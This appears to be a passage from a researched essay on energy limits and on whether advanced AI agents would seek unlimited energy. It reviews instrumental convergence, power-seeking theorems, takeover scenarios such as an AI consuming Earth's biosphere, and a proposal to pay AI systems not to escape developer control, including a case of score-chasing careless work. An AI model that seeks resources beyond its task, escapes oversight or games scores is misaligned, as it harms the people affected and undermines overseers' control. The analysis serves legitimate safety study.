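Reversible computing would hide a civilisation only if the civilisation captured less energy as a result. A swarm that takes in 10 per cent of a star's light has to radiate 10 per cent, however efficiently it computes. But when speed causes most of the loss, a reversible computer that runs at a tenth of the speed uses a hundredth of the power, so a civilisation willing to compute that slowly could manage on 0.1 per cent of the light instead of 10. Wright notes that it would still have to get rid of the entropy of its errors. A civilisation that was aestivating (lying dormant until the universe cooled) might also give off very little heat.

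### How soon a planet overheats

Growth may also stop long before a civilisation becomes visible. In *Waste Heat and Habitability*, Balbi and Lingam (2024) used simple models to estimate how long an Earth-like planet could stay habitable as its energy use grew. In their models, if energy use grew by about 1 per cent a year, waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years of the start of that growth.

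A rough calculation gives a similar answer. The Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of sunlight and radiates it at an effective 255 K. If all of humanity's 2 × 10¹³ W came from fuel, the heat would warm the planet by only about 0.01 degrees, much less than greenhouse gases do. At 1 per cent growth a year, energy use rises a thousandfold in about 690 years, and the heat warms the planet by 10 degrees. After about 870 years, energy use equals the absorbed sunlight and the warming reaches 48 degrees, even without feedbacks such as extra water vapour.

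Solar panels on the ground mostly avoid adding heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But they can't collect more sunlight than reaches the Earth, so growth would run into that limit at about the same time.

Faster growth would bring the problem sooner. World energy demand grew by 2.2 per cent in 2024, and at that rate the thousandfold increase would take about 320 years. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (2026) extends the recent growth of AI's electricity demand and projects that it will match the rest of the world's consumption by about 2050. Such extrapolations can fail quickly, since high energy prices or more efficient chips would slow the growth.

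A civilisation growing at 1 per cent a year would have to move most of its energy use into space more than 2,000 years before it reached Type II. If it stayed on its planet, its energy use would stop growing at around K = 1, and it would be far too faint for the infrared searches to detect.

### Effective accelerationism

Some people treat greater energy capture as a goal in itself. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that began online in 2022, and its supporters want technology, especially AI, to develop as fast as possible. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos, is one of its founders. The movement's early writings describe life, markets and intelligence as products of a thermodynamic tendency to find free energy and use it up. They call for supporting this tendency and measuring progress by the Kardashev scale.

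The physics comes partly from Jeremy England, who co-authored the work on upkeep in cells described earlier. England proposed that matter driven by an outside source of energy can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and dissipating it. His theory builds on the result that the more entropy a process produces, the less likely it is to run backwards rather than forwards. But producing more entropy doesn't make a process more likely than a different one that produces less. Nitrogen and hydrogen, for instance, can stay mixed for years without forming ammonia, as described earlier. The searches are also weak evidence against a strong universal tendency towards ever greater energy capture, though life may be too rare for them to test it.

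Even if the tendency is real, it doesn't follow that anyone should promote it. The philosopher David Hume observed that facts about what is don't by themselves establish what ought to be. People tend to fall ill as they age, but that is no reason to spread disease, and the fact that a forest fire uses up free energy quickly is no reason to start one. If the tendency were unavoidable, it also wouldn't need a movement to support it.

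Supporters of e/acc also argue that abundant energy makes people richer and civilisation harder to destroy. These ordinary reasons for wanting more energy depend on the value of prosperity and survival, so they would stop applying wherever using more energy did people more harm than good.

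## Does needing some free energy mean wanting as much as possible?

An agent that needs free energy has a reason to get enough of it. Whether it also has a reason to get more, which is step 4 of the argument, depends on its goal and on what it must give up to get the extra energy. Researchers who study the risks of advanced AI have made the fullest case that capable agents would take all they could reach. Their case is strong for goals that an agent can keep advancing with more resources, but for goals that a finite amount of energy can achieve, it works only if the agent gives up almost nothing by taking more.

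### How AI theorists argue it

*The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes gathering resources as a drive, meaning a tendency that an advanced AI system will have unless something explicitly counteracts it. Omohundro's usual example is a chess robot whose goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. More computing power would improve its play, and more money would pay for books and tutors, so he expects it to break into computers and rob banks. It would also benefit from acting early, because it could use the resources for longer and keep them from others.

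The best-known version of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), he argued that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims, because these would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Acquiring resources is one such aim, because mature technology could turn matter and free energy into almost anything an agent wanted, including faster computers, spare copies of itself and defences.

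Bostrom also expects that acquiring more energy will eventually take little effort. An advanced agent could build a von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that makes copies of itself from the material it finds and sends them onwards. The agent would need only one successful probe, because the copies would keep spreading until the expansion of the universe carried the remaining galaxies out of reach. Extra energy would then be worth acquiring even if it added very little to the agent's goals.

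Bostrom argues that for an agent that discounts the future at a constant rate, there is never a date after which expansion stops being worthwhile, because discounting reduces the value of the energy a later probe uses and the energy it returns by the same proportion. But the delay between launch and return still matters. Suppose a probe uses one unit of energy and brings back 1,000 units after a century. If the agent discounts at 5 per cent a year, the return is worth 1,000 × e⁻⁵, or 6.7 units, at launch, and the agent sends the probe. At 10 per cent, the return is worth 0.05 units, and the agent never sends one.

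Bostrom limits the claim in other ways. An agent without an efficient way to travel through space may find that gathering more isn't worth the resources it takes, and one that starts late may find that others have already taken everything. His strongest conclusion, that an extremely wide range of goals would lead to unlimited acquisition, concerns an agent with no serious rivals.

### From a finite need to an unlimited one

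Some goals, such as making as many paperclips as possible, can never be completed, and an agent with even one such goal among several will want more energy indefinitely. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that a person who wants to make the world better will always want more, even with enough oxygen to breathe. Similarly, an AI might meet most of its goals with the output of one nuclear power station and still want the rest of the universe for the one goal that remains.

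An agent with a finite goal can also want as many resources as possible if it doubts that it has achieved the goal. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to count them again, then to check the counting, and so on. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if checking has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop. Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about an AI whose only aim is to paint a particular car red.

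The third route is defence, since even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use energy from elsewhere to guard it against accidents and rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that such an agent might keep building defences against aliens who could arrive millions of years later.

Of these routes, only open-ended goals make the value of energy grow in proportion to the amount. The other two have diminishing returns, so how strongly they favor acquiring more energy depends on how quickly the returns diminish and how much an agent must give up to get each further joule.

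### How much certainty is worth buying

Suppose success is worth 1 to an agent and failure 0. With an amount of energy E, its chance of success is 1 − e^(−E/E₀), so each additional E₀ divides the chance of failure by e, about 2.7. Suppose also that each unit of energy costs the agent an amount k of what it values, because gathering energy takes time, wears out machines or provokes other agents. It then does best by maximising

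1 − e^(−E/E₀) − kE.

The agent should stop when another unit would add as much cost as benefit, that is, when e^(−E/E₀)/E₀ = k. Solving for E gives

E = E₀ ln(1/(kE₀)).

If kE₀ is one in a million, the agent would accept a one-in-a-million risk of failure to avoid gathering another E₀. The best amount to gather is then 13.8 E₀. If kE₀ is a million times smaller still, the best amount only doubles. It grows without limit as k goes to zero, but extremely slowly. For example, let E₀ be the yearly output of a one-gigawatt power station. For the agent to want as much energy as the Sun puts out in one second, kE₀ would have to start with more than five billion zeros after the decimal point.

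That result assumes that the chance of failure falls exponentially with energy, as it does when independent checks each catch the same fraction of the remaining errors. If the checks catch the easy errors first and the rest are harder to find, the chance of failure might instead fall as E₀/(E₀ + E). The best amount is then about E₀/√(kE₀), or 1,000 E₀ for the same value of kE₀. If the remaining doubt is about something no check can settle, such as a flaw in the agent's reasoning that affects every check, more energy doesn't help.

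Defence can take far more energy, because the amount needed depends on how much the other side commits. In a standard economic model of a contest, each of two equal rivals wins with a probability equal to its share of the total effort. If each responds optimally to the other, each commits 1/(4k) of energy, where k is the value given up per unit of energy. If k is one millionth per E₀, each commits 250,000 E₀.

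| How energy helps | Best amount if each E₀ costs one in a million |
|---|---|
| Each E₀ divides the risk of failure by e | 14 E₀ |
| Risk of failure falls as E₀/(E₀ + E) | 1,000 E₀ |
| Contest against an equal rival | 250,000 E₀ |
| Value grows in proportion to E | All or nothing |

In the last row, if each unit of energy adds v to the agent's success and obtaining it takes away k, the total gain is (v − k)E. The agent should take all the available energy if v is larger than k and none if it is smaller. Omohundro (2007) expected self-improving systems to adopt reversible computing and other ways of saving energy. Such savings reduce the energy that an agent with a fixed task needs, but for an agent that wants as much computation as possible, they raise v and make even hard-to-obtain energy worth taking.

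So the argument from doubt does show that a finite goal can leave some use for more energy. But it leads to unlimited acquisition only if acquiring more has no downside, or one so small that nothing else the agent cares about outweighs the gain.

### What the formal models prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into theorems. Their agent acts in a world of separate regions. It scores the final state of each region and chooses the strategy with the highest total. It can move resources between regions and use them to take actions it otherwise couldn't. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions that returns all the resources it uses and produces more, such as building and running a solar panel that generates more energy than was used to make it.

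Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, but a "cheap lunch" there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without outside resources. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved that every optimal strategy then takes something from that region. The same is true if the agent does care about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

In their example, the Bit Universe, order serves as fuel, much as the blank tape does in Mandal and Jarzynski's machine. Each region is a row of cells marked 0, 1 or X (disorder). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may value some regions more than others.

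If the agent cares about a region with eight 0s and is indifferent to a neighbouring region with eight ordered cells, it can burn all eight neighbouring cells to turn all eight of its own into 1s. If it leaves the neighbouring cells alone, it has to burn four of its own to turn the other four into 1s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that such an agent will burn all the cells in the region it doesn't care about, or all but one, provided there are enough 0s to change elsewhere.

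The agent strips the region because its goal counts 1s without a limit. If it wanted only five 1s, it would have to burn just two of the neighbour's cells, and if it wanted four, none. The general theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something. They also assume that it finds the best possible strategy. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could do this, but they expect a powerful enough approximation to take the same resources if it could work out how.

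In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues looked at many possible goals at once. Suppose an agent can enter one room directly or walk down a corridor to any of three others, and then stays permanently in the room it chooses. A very patient agent cares only about the reward in that final room. Whenever the single room has the highest reward, swapping its reward with that of any of the other three makes the corridor the better choice. The corridor is therefore the better choice for three times as many arrangements of the rewards as the single room is.

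Turner and colleagues proved a general version for cases where one choice leads to a copy of everything the other offers, plus more. They define an agent's POWER in a state as how well it could do from there, averaged over possible goals, and show that optimal behaviour tends to lead towards states with more POWER. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends this result to slightly suboptimal behaviour.

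The tendency has exceptions. The earlier paper shows that an action can lead to more POWER without being more likely to be the best choice. This could happen, for example, if a risky option is worth 1 for 40 per cent of goals and 0.3 for the rest, while a safe option is worth 0.5 for all of them. The risky option is worth more on average (0.58), but the safe one is better for 60 per cent of goals.

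These theorems are about keeping options open, and a store of free energy usually does that. But in the example, the agent uses no resources to walk down the corridor. If reaching the three rooms used more resources than the best of them was worth, the agent would do better to take the nearest room.

### Do most goals favour taking more?

Something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become a billionaire, because the attempt would take too much time and might fail. So even if energy is useful to nearly everyone, it doesn't follow that nearly everyone should pursue it.

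Gallow tests the claim on an imaginary superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Every complete way the world could turn out gets its own random score. In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to seize a star's energy and the other is to leave the star alone.

When an agent has more options or faces a series of choices, Gallow finds three biases. One is that in many cases the agent is more likely than not to keep its present desires. Another is that it is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. An act with four equally likely outcomes gets the average of four random scores, which is seldom extreme, so it is less likely to come first among many options than an act with one certain outcome.

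The third bias favours choices that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and may take only one. If its desires are random, there is a nine-in-ten chance that it prefers one of the later prizes, so it will probably wait on the first day. This bias could favour acquiring energy that keeps options open. But plans with many later choices also tend to be less predictable, which counts against them. Gallow told readers of a draft that he had no idea which effect would be stronger.

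He also shows that having more choices doesn't necessarily make an agent more secure. If an agent can play another round of Russian roulette each time it survives, playing gives it more possible future choices than walking away.

Gallow's result differs from Turner's largely because the two models use different kinds of goal. Gallow's agent may care about anything, including whether it used a star's energy to reach an outcome. The goals people give machines, such as making paperclips or curing a disease, mostly concern results and leave the means open. Energy is much more likely to help than to harm those goals, so random desires are a poor guide to them. But an AI system's actual goals might include rules about means, and Gallow is right that only evidence about real systems can show how common such rules would be.

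Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that the argument leaves out what the agent would otherwise do. Sharadin rejects the alarming claim that acquiring extreme amounts of resources promotes almost any goal better than acquiring moderate amounts. For example, someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner shop right now is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Extreme amounts do promote almost any goal better than none, but this isn't alarming, because agents will rarely face that choice.

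Bostrom's example of the 32 paperclips suggests a reply, since a million dollars might cover some remote mishap that one dollar wouldn't. But getting the million takes time, which weakens the reply if the agent wants something now. Gallow makes the same point about an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, since stopping to gather resources would delay the delivery. And where extra resources would help a little, Sharadin thinks the reasons to acquire them are probably very weak, so even a small drawback could outweigh them.

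*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) reaches a conclusion between these positions. It argues that the claim that agents with many different goals would seek power is partly true but probably doesn't predict much, because it isn't always possible to tell which of two options gives more power without knowing the agent's goals. The claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. That fits the worked example, since such an agent would have little to fear from opposition and might give up very little to gain more.

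### The price of taking it from others

Most of the free energy that an AI on Earth could easily reach is already in use. Benson-Tilsen and Soares cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10⁷ J of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ J of chemical energy in living things. They argue that larger supplies elsewhere wouldn't protect Earth's, because an agent could take both. *But why would the AI kill us?* adds that burning the biosphere could let an agent launch probes sooner, which might allow them to reach galaxies that would otherwise move out of range.

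The gain would be tiny, though. At 10⁸ J per square metre, all life on Earth's land holds about 1.5 × 10²² J, which the Sun gives off in 40 microseconds. A reply to that post calls such gains a rounding error and concludes that even a very slight preference about humans, for or against, would matter more.

Yudkowsky makes the opposing case in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. An agent that surrounded the Sun with collectors would lose only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it collects by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. He compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion, and says Arnault would refuse. Offering something in return would help only if nobody else could supply it for less.

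The comparison shows that an agent doesn't have a reason to give something up just because it would lose little. But it doesn't show that agents never give, since rich people give up much larger sums for things they care about slightly. The outcome depends on whether the agent has any such preference, and neither physics nor the theory of instrumental convergence can settle that. In the journal *Philosophy of AI*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, partly because they may care at least modestly about people elsewhere.

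Taking energy from other users requires more resources if they can fight back. In the contest between equal rivals, each side loses a quarter of the prize's value and still has only an even chance of winning. If both could reliably agree to commit a thousandth as much, they would have the same chances and lose only a thousandth as much. Benson-Tilsen and Soares agree that an agent would trade and cooperate as long as it gained more that way than by force, but they expect this to protect humans only until the agent becomes much more powerful than all humans combined.

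Designers could also build a penalty into the goal, for example one for every side effect. A small penalty would be enough in the exponential case, where a penalty of one part in a million per E₀ limits the agent to 14 E₀. If value grows in proportion to energy, the penalty on each unit has to exceed that unit's value. The penalty also has to cover everything the agent causes, including what other machines do on its behalf.

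### Are AI systems maximisers at all?

All these calculations assume an agent that compares every available action and picks the best. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a 2018 post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project, objected that chess programs don't work like that. A program's designers define the moves it can consider, and its goal has no meaning outside those moves. With more computing power, it would search more chess positions, but it still couldn't consider actions outside chess, such as robbing a bank.

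*Decision theory doesn't prove that useful strong AIs will* extends the point to more capable systems. An agent can be perfectly consistent, so that nobody can trick it into a series of losing trades, and still care about only part of the world. It might also care about its own actions, such as never making an illegal move, rather than their results. Consistency alone therefore doesn't make an agent seek as many resources as possible.

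This is a good answer to the original chess example. It is less reassuring about an AI agent that can run programs, spend money and hire people, because those actions are among the ones it considers. The 2018 post acknowledges that a chess player with the abilities of a military drone might well use them.

Another proposal is to build agents that stop when a result is good enough, as the economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1956. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that this might not be safe, because one way to get a good enough result is to build a powerful maximiser and let it do the work. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness* that a lazy person may still be glad to create a hard-working servant. They also doubt that companies would train for laziness, since persistent agents are more profitable. They predict that any laziness produced by training would disappear as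 a system became more capable, but they base this on their view of how planning works and offer no experiment to test it.

*Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* offers a more hopeful view. It argues that evolution selected animals for survival, whereas developers select AI systems for doing tasks well. By default, this produces systems that apply their intelligence when someone gives them a task or a role. Such a system would gather only as much energy as its task seemed to require, although an open-ended task could require a great deal.

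Training can still produce wants that nobody intended. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* argues that such wants aren't dangerous in themselves if satisfying them takes few resources. Human hunger came from evolutionary pressure to get enough food, and a meal satisfies it. Such wants become dangerous when an AI's best way to satisfy them is to escape its developers' control, so the proposal is to give the AI what it wants in exchange for not trying to escape. Its main case is a system that mostly wants to help but does careless work because it also wants a high score, which the proposal describes as somewhat similar to the current situation.

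A desire for a high score would be satiable if the score had a maximum and the system could be sure of reaching it. Researchers could test whether an AI agent's demand for energy levels off in the same way by giving it a task it can finish, offering it more electricity or computing power at a small cost, and recording how much it takes after finishing. Varying the cost would show whether it behaves more like the agent that stops at 14 E₀ or the agent that takes everything.
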